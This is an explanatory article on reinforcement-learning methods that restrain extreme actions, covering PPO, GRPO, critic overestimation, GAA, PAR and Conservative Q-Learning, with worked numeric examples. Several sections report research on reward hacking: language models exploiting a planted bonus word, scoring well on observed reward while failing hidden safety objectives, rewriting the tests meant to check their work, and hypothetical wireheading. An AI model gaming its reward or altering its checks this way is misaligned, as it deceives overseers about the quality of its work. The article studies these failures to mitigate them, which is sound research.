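# Using learned value functions to make reinforcement-learning policies less extreme

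## Value functions, proxy rewards and extreme actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards for its actions. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Robot arms, game-playing programs and chatbots all fit this scheme. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In current systems, the policy is almost always a neural network, which training adjusts to make rewarding actions more likely.

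Many training methods also learn an estimate of how much reward will follow from each state or action. Training usually uses this estimate to push the policy toward the highest-scoring actions, but can also use it to restrain the policy. When one action's estimated value is far higher than all the others, the action may be good, or the high value may come from an error in the estimate or a loophole in the reward. Conservatism here means giving up some estimated value to avoid actions whose estimates may be wrong or whose effects may be harmful.

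### Values, advantages and critics

An agent's objective is the expected return: the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions that build on it. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Each determines the other:

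V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that might come next. Combining the two lines gives the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the policy's next action. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. A program can therefore learn before an episode ends, by moving its estimate for one state toward the observed reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping, and it also passes errors in the next state's estimate back to the earlier state's.

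The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, so it averages to zero over the policy's own choices. An actor-critic method trains one network as the policy (the actor) and another to learn the value function and supply the advantages (the critic). The basic update follows the gradient of log π(a | s) · A(s, a), which makes actions with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. Subtracting V(s) makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected direction.

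The best-known method of this family is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. PPO runs the current policy, estimates an advantage for each action it took, and then improves the policy over several passes through the same data. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

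min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further benefit in that update. The clipped version averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without any clipping or penalty, the average was −0.39 because the score on one task was very low.

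The clip limits how far the policy moves in one update, measured from the policy just before that update. It doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many updates, or check whether the advantage estimates are accurate.

PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation. At each step t, the surprise is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and the advantage is the sum of this and all later surprises, with the one l steps ahead multiplied by (γλ)ˡ. Setting λ = 1 gives the actual return from step t minus the critic's prediction. Lower values of λ rely more on the critic's intermediate predictions, which reduces noise but introduces errors from the critic.

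### Training without a critic

Many language-model trainers no longer use a critic. The critic is typically a second model about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token because the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) cited both problems and proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the trainer samples a group of answers (64 in that work), scores them all, and uses the group's average reward in place of V. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer receives this same advantage. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the recipe for training reasoning models has converged on baselines of this kind.

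GRPO trains no critic, which is awkward for any method that uses a value function to restrain the policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) distinguishes a token-level view of language models, where each token is an action, from a completion-level view, where the whole answer is a single action. GRPO gives advantages only in the completion-level sense. It can show that one answer did much better than the others in its group, but it doesn't estimate which tokens made the difference, so a rule that penalises tokens with unusually high advantages lacks the estimates it needs. GRPO's advantages are also measured in standard deviations rather than units of reward. If one answer in sixteen is right and the reward is 0 or 1, every token of the right answer gets an advantage of nearly 4. Restraining individual tokens therefore requires training a critic, and the alternative is to restrain whole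 answers.

Training a critic is less unusual than it was a year or two ago. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, which trains a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few samples. GRPO caught up as the batches grew, but it needed larger batches to do so on longer and more complex tasks. When language models worked in a computer terminal, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512, using about a quarter of the compute. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic-based method that samples one answer per prompt, and reports that it was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

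These critics may not be reliable enough to restrain a policy, and any method that uses their predictions to detect danger is exposed to their flaws. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that a critic with the usual unbounded output predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1 even though the reward could only be 0 or 1. Restricting the output to that range stabilised training. They also found that a critic whose training targets included its own earlier predictions could score almost perfectly on a standard measure of fit while the policy's training remained unstable.

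### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Even when each estimate is unbiased, the largest one is too high on average as an estimate of the chosen option's value. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their illustration, which the article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all truly worth zero, and their independent estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses by the estimates should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The bias arises because choosing the highest estimate tends to select an option whose value was overestimated.

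Overestimation gets worse as the number of actions grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) analyzes the case of m equally good actions whose value estimates have independent errors distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The expected overestimate for the action with the highest estimate is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.6 for four actions and 0.82 for ten. For a language model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens, it would be nearly 1, the largest possible error.

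Overestimation can occur even when the errors are not independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero and have mean square C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors and however they are related.

Q-learning, an older method that learns action values and always takes the highest, builds the problem into its training target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that the overestimate at s′ becomes part of the target for the state before it, and then for the state before that. This is harmful because in practice the errors are uneven and can change the ranking of actions, whereas an equal rise in every value would not. van Hasselt and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent on Atari games, which are deterministic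 and so remove one source of noise, and compared its value estimates with the returns it obtained. In the six games they illustrate, the estimates were consistently above the returns by the end, and in two where the gap became extreme, the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began. They then used one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it, which lowered the estimates and raised the scores on several games.

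An actor-critic method takes no explicit maximum, but its policy drifts toward actions the critic rates highly, so it favours overestimates in much the same way, only more slowly. An agent that keeps interacting with its environment is partly protected, because when it tries an overrated action it gets a poor reward and the estimate comes down. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this correction because the agent learns from a fixed record of some behaviour policy's actions, such as the treatments doctors chose for past patients. Levine and colleagues point out that improving on the record means acting differently from it. This leads the agent toward out-of-distribution actions, which are absent or very rare in the data and whose estimated values are therefore guesses. Conservative Q-Learning, which deliberately lowers the estimates for such actions, was developed for this setting.

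### Four actions

In a simple example of these quantities, an agent makes one decision in one state. Its training starts from a trusted or initial policy, called the base policy.

| Action | Base probability | Estimated value | Advantage | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | −0.77 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.23 | 2 |
| C | 0.19 | 3 | 1.23 | 3 |
| D | 0.01 | 10 | 8.23 | −5 |

The estimated value of the state is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.19 × 3 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.77, and each action's advantage is its estimated value minus 1.77. Replacing D's estimated value of 10 with its true value of −5 gives the true value of the base policy, 1.62. A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value takes D and gets −5. The best available policy always takes C and gets 3.

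The estimate for D is off by 15, but the estimate for the state is off by only 0.15, because the base policy takes D one time in a hundred. Anyone who checked this critic against the base policy's average results would think it fairly accurate. The error matters only once training starts using the critic to change the policy.

Training moves toward D gradually. If the policy has one adjustable score per action (a softmax), the gradient on each score is the action's probability times its advantage. At the start, this is −0.385 for A, 0.069 for B, 0.234 for C and 0.082 for D. C therefore gains faster than D at first, and the policy's true value rises, so a run can look healthy for some time before it goes wrong. But D's advantage stays positive as long as any other action has probability left, so exact gradient ascent on these estimates ends with D alone.

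### Where the error comes from

The table does not show why D is estimated at 10 but is worth −5. There are at least three possible explanations, and each requires a different fix.

The critic may be wrong about D because its training data included few or no examples of D, so it extrapolated. In that case the only problem is missing data, and a few trials of D would bring the estimate down.

The critic may also estimate the reward accurately when the reward itself doesn't match what people want. Designers can seldom write down the true reward, the objective they intend, so they train on a proxy reward, such as a model of human preferences. If the proxy reward for D really is 10, more trials will only confirm the critic's estimate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyses the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. Optimisation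 then increases the true reward and the noise in proportion to their variances, so with normal distributions and equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is noise. Under that model, raising the proxy reward still raises the true reward, but by a smaller amount. In the paper's experiments, however, the true reward rose and then fell, so random noise cannot be the only cause of the mismatch.

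The remaining possibility is that D does its task well, earns its 10, and breaks something worth 15 that the reward doesn't measure. Strictly, this is also a reward error, but it deserves separate treatment because more accurate measurement of what the reward already covers would not fix it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the relevant features can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. It also recounts a proof that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from reward hacking, defined as raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or fail to improve it.

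In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan (2026) rewrote a set of small grid-world safety tests as text and gave them to current language models. Before any further training, the models scored well on the reward they could observe and poorly on hidden safety objectives. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened the gap between the two scores, because the models were competent enough to settle into a rewarding strategy before they came across a safer one.

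### What makes an action extreme

Action D is extreme in more than one sense, and methods of restraint differ in which of these they target. Its estimated value is far above the policy's average, with an advantage of 8.23 compared with 1.23 for the next-highest action. It is rare, with a base probability of 0.01. If the damage comes from a side effect, D also has large consequences.

Outside the example, these properties do not always occur together. A misspelt word is rare in a language model's output and changes very little. An agent that deletes a customer's files may be taking a common action of middling estimated value. The right answer to a hard mathematics problem that the policy nearly always fails is both rare and far above average in value, and there is nothing wrong with it. If D's true value were 10, a policy cautious enough to choose C would lose 7 in value. A rule that uses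 only the estimates and the base probabilities cannot distinguish that case from the one in the table, because those two columns would be the same in both cases.

### The KL penalty

The usual remedy is to penalise the new policy for differing from the base policy. The trainer maximises E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base), where β is the penalty strength and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/π_base(a)) over the new policy's choices. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the best policy under this objective is the base policy tilted toward reward: each action's base probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, so an action with base probability zero stays at zero. In the four-action example, a policy that always takes D has a divergence of 4.6 and one that always takes C has 1.7, and β determines whether that difference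 outweighs D's apparent lead. The divergence doesn't depend on estimated value, so an excellent rare action is penalised as much as an equally rare disastrous one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy. The same paper notes that some large training runs for reasoning now omit the penalty, on the argument that a model learning to reason at length should move far from its starting point.

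## Penalising tokens whose estimated advantage is unusually high

The KL penalty discourages a policy from moving away from the base policy, regardless of the estimated value of its new choices. Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF (GAA), introduced in a forum post of the same name, uses these estimates during training to make a token less likely when its estimated value is suspiciously far above those of the alternatives. GAA modifies PPO as used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model trains on the reward model's scores.

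GAA is based on the idea that a relevant, coherent answer depends on many tokens fitting together, so using a few particular tokens more often shouldn't change its quality much. If such a small change greatly increases the reward, the policy has probably found a flaw in the reward model. The post calls such a policy sharp, meaning it scores far above the policies most similar to it. GAA aims to steer training toward policies whose neighbours also score well.

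The argument is weaker outside fluent text. In mathematics, one correct digit can determine the whole reward, and GAA would penalise that digit because its estimated advantage would be unusually high.

### The update rule

Ideally, the trainer would check every possible next token for an excessive advantage. But the critic evaluates one text at a time, so this would mean running it once for each token in the vocabulary, at every position. GAA checks only the most probable token, called the greedy token, on the grounds that training eventually makes the highest-valued token the most probable one. Each round of training then has four steps:

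1. The policy writes an answer by sampling tokens as usual. At each position, the trainer also records the greedy token x*, without adding it to the answer.
2. The critic supplies the greedy token's advantage as a difference of two values: A(x*) = V(text so far, then x*) − V(text so far).
3. The trainer subtracts the advantage of the token x that the policy actually sampled, and expresses the difference in standard deviations of the sampled tokens' advantages. This is σ, the greedy token's gain.
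4. The trainer computes one gradient for the sampled tokens and another for the greedy tokens, and adds a weighted sum of the two to the network's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + a · ∇J(x) + b · ∇J(x*)

J is the training objective. The coefficient a is never negative and scales the ordinary update. The coefficient b is never positive, so it pushes down the probability of a greedy token with a positive advantage. With η for the probability of the greedy token, the coefficients are:

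a = (1 − η)(1 + σ) + η(1 − σ)¹⁰

b = −(1 − η)σ − η(1 − (1 − σ)¹⁰)

With no gain, a is 1 and b is 0, which is ordinary training. Some other values are:

| Gain σ | Probability η | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | −0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.35 | −0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.80 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | −1.00 |

The formulas behave this way only while σ is between 0 and 1. At σ = 3 and η = 0.5, b would be about +510, which would hugely favour the suspicious token, so an implementation has to scale or cap σ. The post allows constant multipliers on σ and η, and fixes the exponent at 10 because changing it made little difference in testing.

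A small gain draws a much larger penalty when the greedy token is already probable. The sampled tokens' advantages average zero, so the greedy token's expected gain over them is simply its own advantage. Writing V(x) for the value of the text after adding x, this is

A(x*) = Σ π(x) · (V(x*) − V(x)), summed over all the other tokens x.

The probabilities in this sum add up to only 1 − η. If the greedy token has probability 0.9, an advantage of 1 means that it is worth 10 more than the average alternative, but at probability 0.1 the same advantage means it is worth only 1.1 more. A given advantage is therefore a stronger sign of an outlier when the token is probable. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one token may also have collapsed into repeating itself. In that case, *a* falls toward 0, which is intended to let the policy unlearn its last few updates. When the greedy token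 is improbable, *a* can rise toward 2 to restore training on parameters that the penalty affects but other tokens also need.

A difference of two values is a special case of generalized advantage estimation, the method PPO normally uses. It corresponds to λ = 0, assuming no discounting and no reward at that token. GAA can't easily use a higher λ because the answer never continues from the greedy token, so there is no later reward to observe. But λ = 0 also makes the estimate depend most on the critic, so any errors in the critic's values pass directly into GAA's advantages.

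### Restraining the wrong action

In the four-action example, the most likely action at the start is A, with probability 0.50 and an advantage of −0.77, so GAA has nothing to penalise. It can't penalise D, the disastrous action with an estimated value of 10, until training has made D the most likely action. That would be late, because under ordinary exact gradient ascent D's probability is about 0.44 when this happens, and the policy's true value has already fallen to about −0.7.

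Before that, the penalty would fall on C, the best action available. Training moves toward C first, and C becomes the likeliest action at a probability of about 0.36. Its advantage is then 0.8, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, which gives a = 1.06 and b = −0.78. For a policy with one adjustable score per action, the average combined push on the leading action's score is its advantage multiplied by

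η(1 − σ)¹⁰ − σ(1 − η)(1 − 2η)

For C this is −0.12, so the penalty outweighs the ordinary update and C's score falls. D, at a probability of 0.014, is not penalised and keeps growing.

The same formula shows a limit on GAA once D leads. The second term is negative only while η is below one half. Above that, the ordinary update outweighs the penalty at any σ between 0 and 1, so the penalty slows D's rise without reversing it. A real language model shares its parameters among all tokens and may behave differently, but the rule does not guarantee that a policy will stop using a loophole it has already adopted.

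### The "Nietzsche" experiment

The experiment tested GAA on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The reward came from a classifier that scores how positive a text is, from about −0.5 to 0.5. The reward was deliberately flawed so that any text containing the word "Nietzsche" received 1.0, about twice the most a policy could earn without it. The experiment compared 50 agents trained with GAA to 50 trained with conventional RLHF, all using the prompt "Of the existential philosophers,". GAA's settings had been tuned on a different prompt and bonus word.

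The conventional agents earned well over 0.5 and used the bonus word in 85% of their outputs, compared with 26% for the GAA agents. The GAA agents' outputs also stayed much closer to the original model's in KL divergence and were about as varied as the conventional agents'. Excluding the bonus, the two groups' classifier scores differed by −0.002 ± 0.025, which is not statistically significant.

GAA clearly reduced use of the loophole, but the experiment doesn't show that it improved the true reward. The clean classifier measures only positivity, which inserting a philosopher's name barely affects, so the conventional agents weren't penalised for hacking. The author suspected that human judges would have marked them down for repetition, but thought of adding a repetition penalty only after seeing the results, and so left the test unchanged.

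The restraint also did not last, as the GAA agents averaged below 0.5 for most of training but rose above it near the end. A penalty that slows a takeover without preventing it would be expected to produce this rise, although an average of 26% could also come from a minority of agents that hacked fully while the rest did not. Longer training would help distinguish these explanations. A comparison with conventional runs that stopped earlier or had a stronger KL penalty would also be useful, because either change might produce the same combination of lower proxy reward and smaller drift.

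GAA needs an extra pass through the network for each batch and an extra gradient calculation. On one GPU, training took between 1.52 times (for 8 answers of 4 tokens) and 2.42 times (for 32 answers of 32 tokens) as long as conventional RLHF. Current reasoning models write answers of many thousands of tokens, far longer than those tested.

### Are hacking policies sharp?

The author also looked for sharpness directly in the network's parameters. As he or she acknowledges, a steep peak among policies need not be a steep peak among parameters, because the network turns parameters into token probabilities in a complicated way.

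The test measured how the training objective changed as an agent's parameters moved in the direction where the objective curved most strongly. This direction was found using the Hessian, the matrix of the objective's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. The test covered ten conventionally trained agents under each kind of reward. Small moves had similar effects on hacking and non-hacking agents, but with larger moves the objective fell much further for the hacking agents. The difference was greater when only the last layer moved, which is the layer that converts the network's internal state into token probabilities. The objective then barely changed for the non-hacking agents, but dropped sharply in one direction for the hacking agents.

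Part of this contrast may come from the size of the reward. In this test, the flawed reward rose by 1.0 every time the bonus word appeared, with no upper limit, and the hacking agents produced it constantly. Multiplying any reward by ten multiplies its curvature by ten, so a policy earning a far larger reward will tend to sit on a sharper peak whether or not it is hacking. A fairer test would compare hacking and honest policies that earn similar rewards. The author did not measure any GAA agents, so it is unknown whether GAA leads to flatter regions. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later tested the sharpness idea by penalising large gradients.

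### Objections to the method

Several commenters doubted that the result would carry over to other settings. One pointed out that the experiment suits GAA unusually well, because there was only one token to avoid and GAA penalises one token at each step. With two bonus tokens, GAA would penalise whichever was ahead and let the other catch up, as happens with C and D in the four-action example. The post suggests changing the network to output a value for every possible next token, so that the trainer could penalise all the outliers at once. The same commenter also wanted a test with two reward models, one to train on and one to stand for the true reward, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. That would replace the planted bonus word with the reward model's own errors, which are likely to be spread across many tokens.

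Another commenter found the sign flip "a bit hacky" and proposed smoothing the reward instead. The policy would train on R′(τ), the average reward over many slightly altered copies of an answer τ, rather than on R(τ), the reward for τ itself. The idea is that an elaborate trick stops working when small details change. This is more principled, but it would do little against the hack planted in the experiment, which GAA does reduce. If the bonus word is one token in an answer of twenty, changing one token at random leaves it in place nineteen times out of twenty. An honest answer worth 0.5 would keep a smoothed reward of about 0.5, and the hack would keep about 0.975. The author welcomed the suggestions without defending the sign flip.

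The deepest disagreement was over whether hacks are sharp for capable agents. One commenter compared two ways of taking a mathematics test. A student who does the mathematics while tired might score 60% instead of 80%, but one who cheats while tired may be caught and get nothing, so cheating is the sharp policy. If the student is far cleverer than the teacher, however, even clumsy cheating succeeds, and the policy is no longer sharp. The author replied that an agent's intelligence doesn't alter where the proxy reward and the true objective diverge, although it might change which policies the agent reaches. The commenter answered that when landing a plane on an aircraft carrier, a pilot who needs ten seconds to react will crash after any late mistake, while one who reacts in a tenth of a second can correct it, so the same plan tolerates more error when the pilot is more capable. An agent that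 searches more widely is also more likely to find the few hacks that aren't sharp, even if 99% of them are.

The commenter's argument is stronger. If sharpness measures how much reward a policy loses when it changes slightly, then it depends on whether the agent can recover from the change, which depends partly on the agent's ability. The author's example assumes that recovery is impossible. In it, an agent seizes control of its reward signal (wireheading) through five exact actions, and getting only four right earns almost nothing. An agent that noticed a failed fifth action and repeated it would avoid that loss. Another commenter made much the same point, warning that a penalty on fragile plans could select for "wireheading with error-correction".

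Defenders of GAA claimed only that, as a rule of thumb, simple and reliable plans are more likely to be desirable. The author was also pessimistic about using any adversarial training method on an agent aware of its own situation. On that reading, GAA is an initial safeguard for weaker systems. It also remains a proof of concept, with no known replication on a larger model or with a reward model trained on real human preferences.

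More recent methods also adjust advantages, but use a criterion other than size to choose which ones to reduce. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that rewrote the tests meant to check their work. Its method computes a "shortcut" score from the model's internal activity and reduces the advantage of answers that score above average. An unusually good but legitimate answer can therefore keep its full advantage, provided that the score distinguishes it from a hack. Answers that score below average get no matching bonus, because a bonus would teach the model to hide the signal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead checks whether a small change in the reward model would reverse an advantage's sign.

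### Capping what an answer can earn

A simpler way to limit extreme advantages is to limit the rewards that produce them. Trainers have long clipped rewards at a fixed maximum, and *ODIN* (2024) found that a well-chosen cap helped PPO when answers stayed close to their original length. But a hard cap gives the policy no reason to improve above the limit and no protection below it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they revised in 2026, proposed a smooth version called Preference as Reward (PAR). The trainer scores the policy's answer and one or more reference answers from the starting model, and then uses

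r_PAR = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the policy's answer and for a reference answer. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the reward model's predicted probability that a person would prefer the new answer. It rises fastest when the two answers are equally good, which is roughly where training starts, and levels off as the new answer pulls ahead. Raising the lead from 0 to 1 adds 0.23, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004.

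The four-action example shows the effect when we treat each action as a whole answer and take the references from the base policy. The last two columns give the best policy under a KL penalty. The penalty strength is 1 for the raw reward and 0.188 for PAR, which makes C equally attractive relative to B in both cases.

| Action | Raw reward | PAR reward | Probability, raw | Probability, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
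| A | 1 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| B | 2 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| C | 3 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| D | 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

The policy's true value is −4.8 with raw rewards and 1.7 with PAR, slightly better than the base policy's 1.62. PAR protects the policy from the start, whereas GAA does so only after D becomes likely. But D still has the highest reward under PAR, so without the KL penalty or early stopping, the policy would end up choosing only D.

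Fu and colleagues found that PAR delays reward hacking but does not eliminate it. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO and compared PAR with seven other remedies, including clipping. A separate language model judged how often each policy's answers beat the starting model's. When the policy was trained on the raw reward, the reward kept rising while this win rate fell. PAR's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following, was at least five percentage points higher than any alternative's. In a second pass through the data, PAR held steady while the two closest alternatives declined. PAR worked about as well with one reference answer as with ten, but much worse with none.

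Much of the benefit seems to come from a steadier critic. Very large rewards make returns vary widely, which makes them harder for the critic to predict, and the resulting advantages lead to overly aggressive updates. Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward has an absolute value below 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With the discount factor of 0.999 from their first set of experiments, this bound is a million, so the theorem explains little by itself. Their training curves are better evidence, because the critic's errors were smaller and more stable with PAR.

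Further runs used four base models and a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness. Under PPO with raw rewards, the win rate of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 model fell to zero, while PAR kept training stable. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed with raw rewards, but its win rate stayed above 0.6 with PAR. PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no critic to stabilise. Llama's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw rewards and ended near 0.62 with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no lasting reward hacking under GRPO and finished slightly higher without PAR (0.84) than with it (0.81). For Llama, direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning, reached about 0.74, higher than GRPO with or without PAR.

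These tests are much broader than GAA's, though they still cover only conversation and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Language models did most of the judging. In a check on 200 comparisons, two authors preferred the policy's answer 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%. PAR did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit was keeping performance high for longer, which made the choice of when to stop training less important.

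PAR's protection also depends on the loophole earning far more reward than honest answers do. Fu and colleagues found that predicted preferences stopped tracking the judge's verdicts above about 0.8, well below PAR's ceiling of 1, so a policy can still gain reward in the unreliable range. A loophole that earns only modestly more reward may also never reach the flat part of the curve. In the "Nietzsche" experiment, with a neutral reference answer scored at 0, PAR would turn the best honest answer's 0.5 into 0.62 and a hacked answer's 1.0 into 0.73. Moving from the best honest answer to the hacked one would still add almost 90% as much reward as moving from the neutral answer to the best honest one.

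## Lowering the estimated value of actions missing from the data

GAA and PAR respond to the size of a score, so they hold back excellent actions as well as faulty ones. Offline reinforcement learning methods instead respond to how much data supports the score. They let the policy pursue well-supported high values, but treat high values as unreliable for actions that rarely or never appear in the data.

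### Learning from a fixed dataset

Each record in an offline dataset holds a state, the action someone took there, the reward and the next state. The agent can't test its estimates until training is over. Levine and colleagues recommend offline training where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, for example when a sales chatbot would need a human customer for every trial.

Bootstrapping can spread one bad estimate to earlier states. Suppose an episode has three steps, the only reward comes at the end, and γ is 0.9. In the last state, every record shows the same action, which earns 1. The critic has no data on the alternative and happens to value it at 10. Q-learning then trains the second state's value toward 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 0.9, and the first state's toward 8.1 instead of 0.81. Even thousands of records from the first two states wouldn't help, because they supply only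 a reward of zero and the next state, and the rest of the target comes from the critic.

Longer training can make this worse. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an ordinary actor-critic method learned to control a simulated running robot from a fixed dataset. The policy's actual return rose at first and then fell sharply. More data did not generally prevent the fall, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting.

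### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the critic learns. Ordinary training minimises the Bellman error, the squared gap between Q(s, a) and its target y = r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]. The simplest form of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) adds a charge for high values:

α · E_μ[Q(s, a)] + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

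Here μ is a distribution over actions, usually the current policy, and α is the penalty strength. If α is large enough, every estimate ends up below the true value. That is more pessimism than the agent needs, since training the policy depends only on the average value of the actions it chooses. The second form therefore raises the values of the data's own actions:

α · ( E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

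The effect is easiest to see when the critic stores a separate number for each action. Let p(a) be the action's share of the data in that state. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) to zero gives α(μ(a) − p(a)) + p(a)(Q(s, a) − y) = 0, and so

Q(s, a) = y − α · ( μ(a)/p(a) − 1 )

An action's estimated value falls if the policy chooses it more often than it appears in the data, and rises if the policy chooses it less often. For an action that never appears in the data, p(a) is zero and the formula puts no limit on how far its value can fall, so the theory assumes that every action appears at least occasionally.

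Kumar and colleagues mostly used a version that replaces the first average with a soft maximum, log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). The downward push on each action's estimate is then α times the difference between the action's softmax probability and its share of the data. An action whose estimate is far above the rest receives nearly all of the push. If action C is estimated at 3 and action D at 10, D's softmax probability is 0.999. CQL therefore pushes D's estimate down immediately, unlike GAA.

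### One update on two actions

Take C and D on their own. The base policy chooses them in the ratio 19 to 1, so let the data shares be 0.95 and 0.05, and suppose that training has already moved the policy to choose each of them half the time. The second form of CQL gives these values:

| | C | D | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| Target y, without CQL | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
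| CQL, α = 1 | 3.47 | 1 | 2.24 |
| CQL, α = 2 | 3.95 | −8 | −2.03 |

At α = 1, D's estimate falls by 9 and C's rises by 0.47, which puts them in the right order. The policy's average estimate is still far too high, at 2.24 instead of −1. The order is right once α is above 0.74, but the average doesn't drop below its true value until α is above 1.76.

The policy also has to change gradually. If it jumped to choosing C every time, the next update at α = 1 would set D's estimated value to 11, because D is in the data and the policy would no longer be choosing it. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee for their full algorithm requires the policy to change slowly, and they gave the policy a learning rate three to ten times lower than the critic's.

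### What the lower bound covers

Averaging the formula for Q over the policy's own choices turns the penalty into

α · Σₐ π(a) · ( π(a)/p(a) − 1 ) = α · Σₐ (π(a) − p(a))² / p(a)

This is zero when the policy matches the data and positive otherwise. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value if α is large enough to outweigh the errors from a limited sample. More data lowers the α required. The guarantee covers the policy's average value, not the value of each action, as C's estimate of 3.47 illustrates. It also assumes that μ equals the policy and that the critic can represent every value exactly. Kumar and colleagues extend the proof to linear critics and to a simplified model of neural networks, but not to deep networks in general.

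In practice the bound held on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot, where CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 below the returns the policy earned. Estimates from the first form, without the compensating term, were 23 to 157 below. A common alternative, taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of 20 critics, gave values that were 2,000 to 900,000 too high.

CQL also penalises a policy for departing from the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that its policy maximises estimated return minus α times the sum above, which measures distance from the behaviour policy much as KL divergence does. In a single decision, the CQL penalty multiplies each action's share of the data by 1 + A/(2α), as long as none of these factors is negative. An action's probability therefore grows linearly with its advantage, rather than exponentially as under the KL penalty.

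If the base policy in the four-action example collected the data, CQL with α = 1 produces a policy that gives D a probability of 0.05 and has a true value of 1.64, just above the base policy's 1.62. With a KL penalty set so that the policy favours C over B to the same degree, D's probability is 0.17 and the policy's true value is 0.72.

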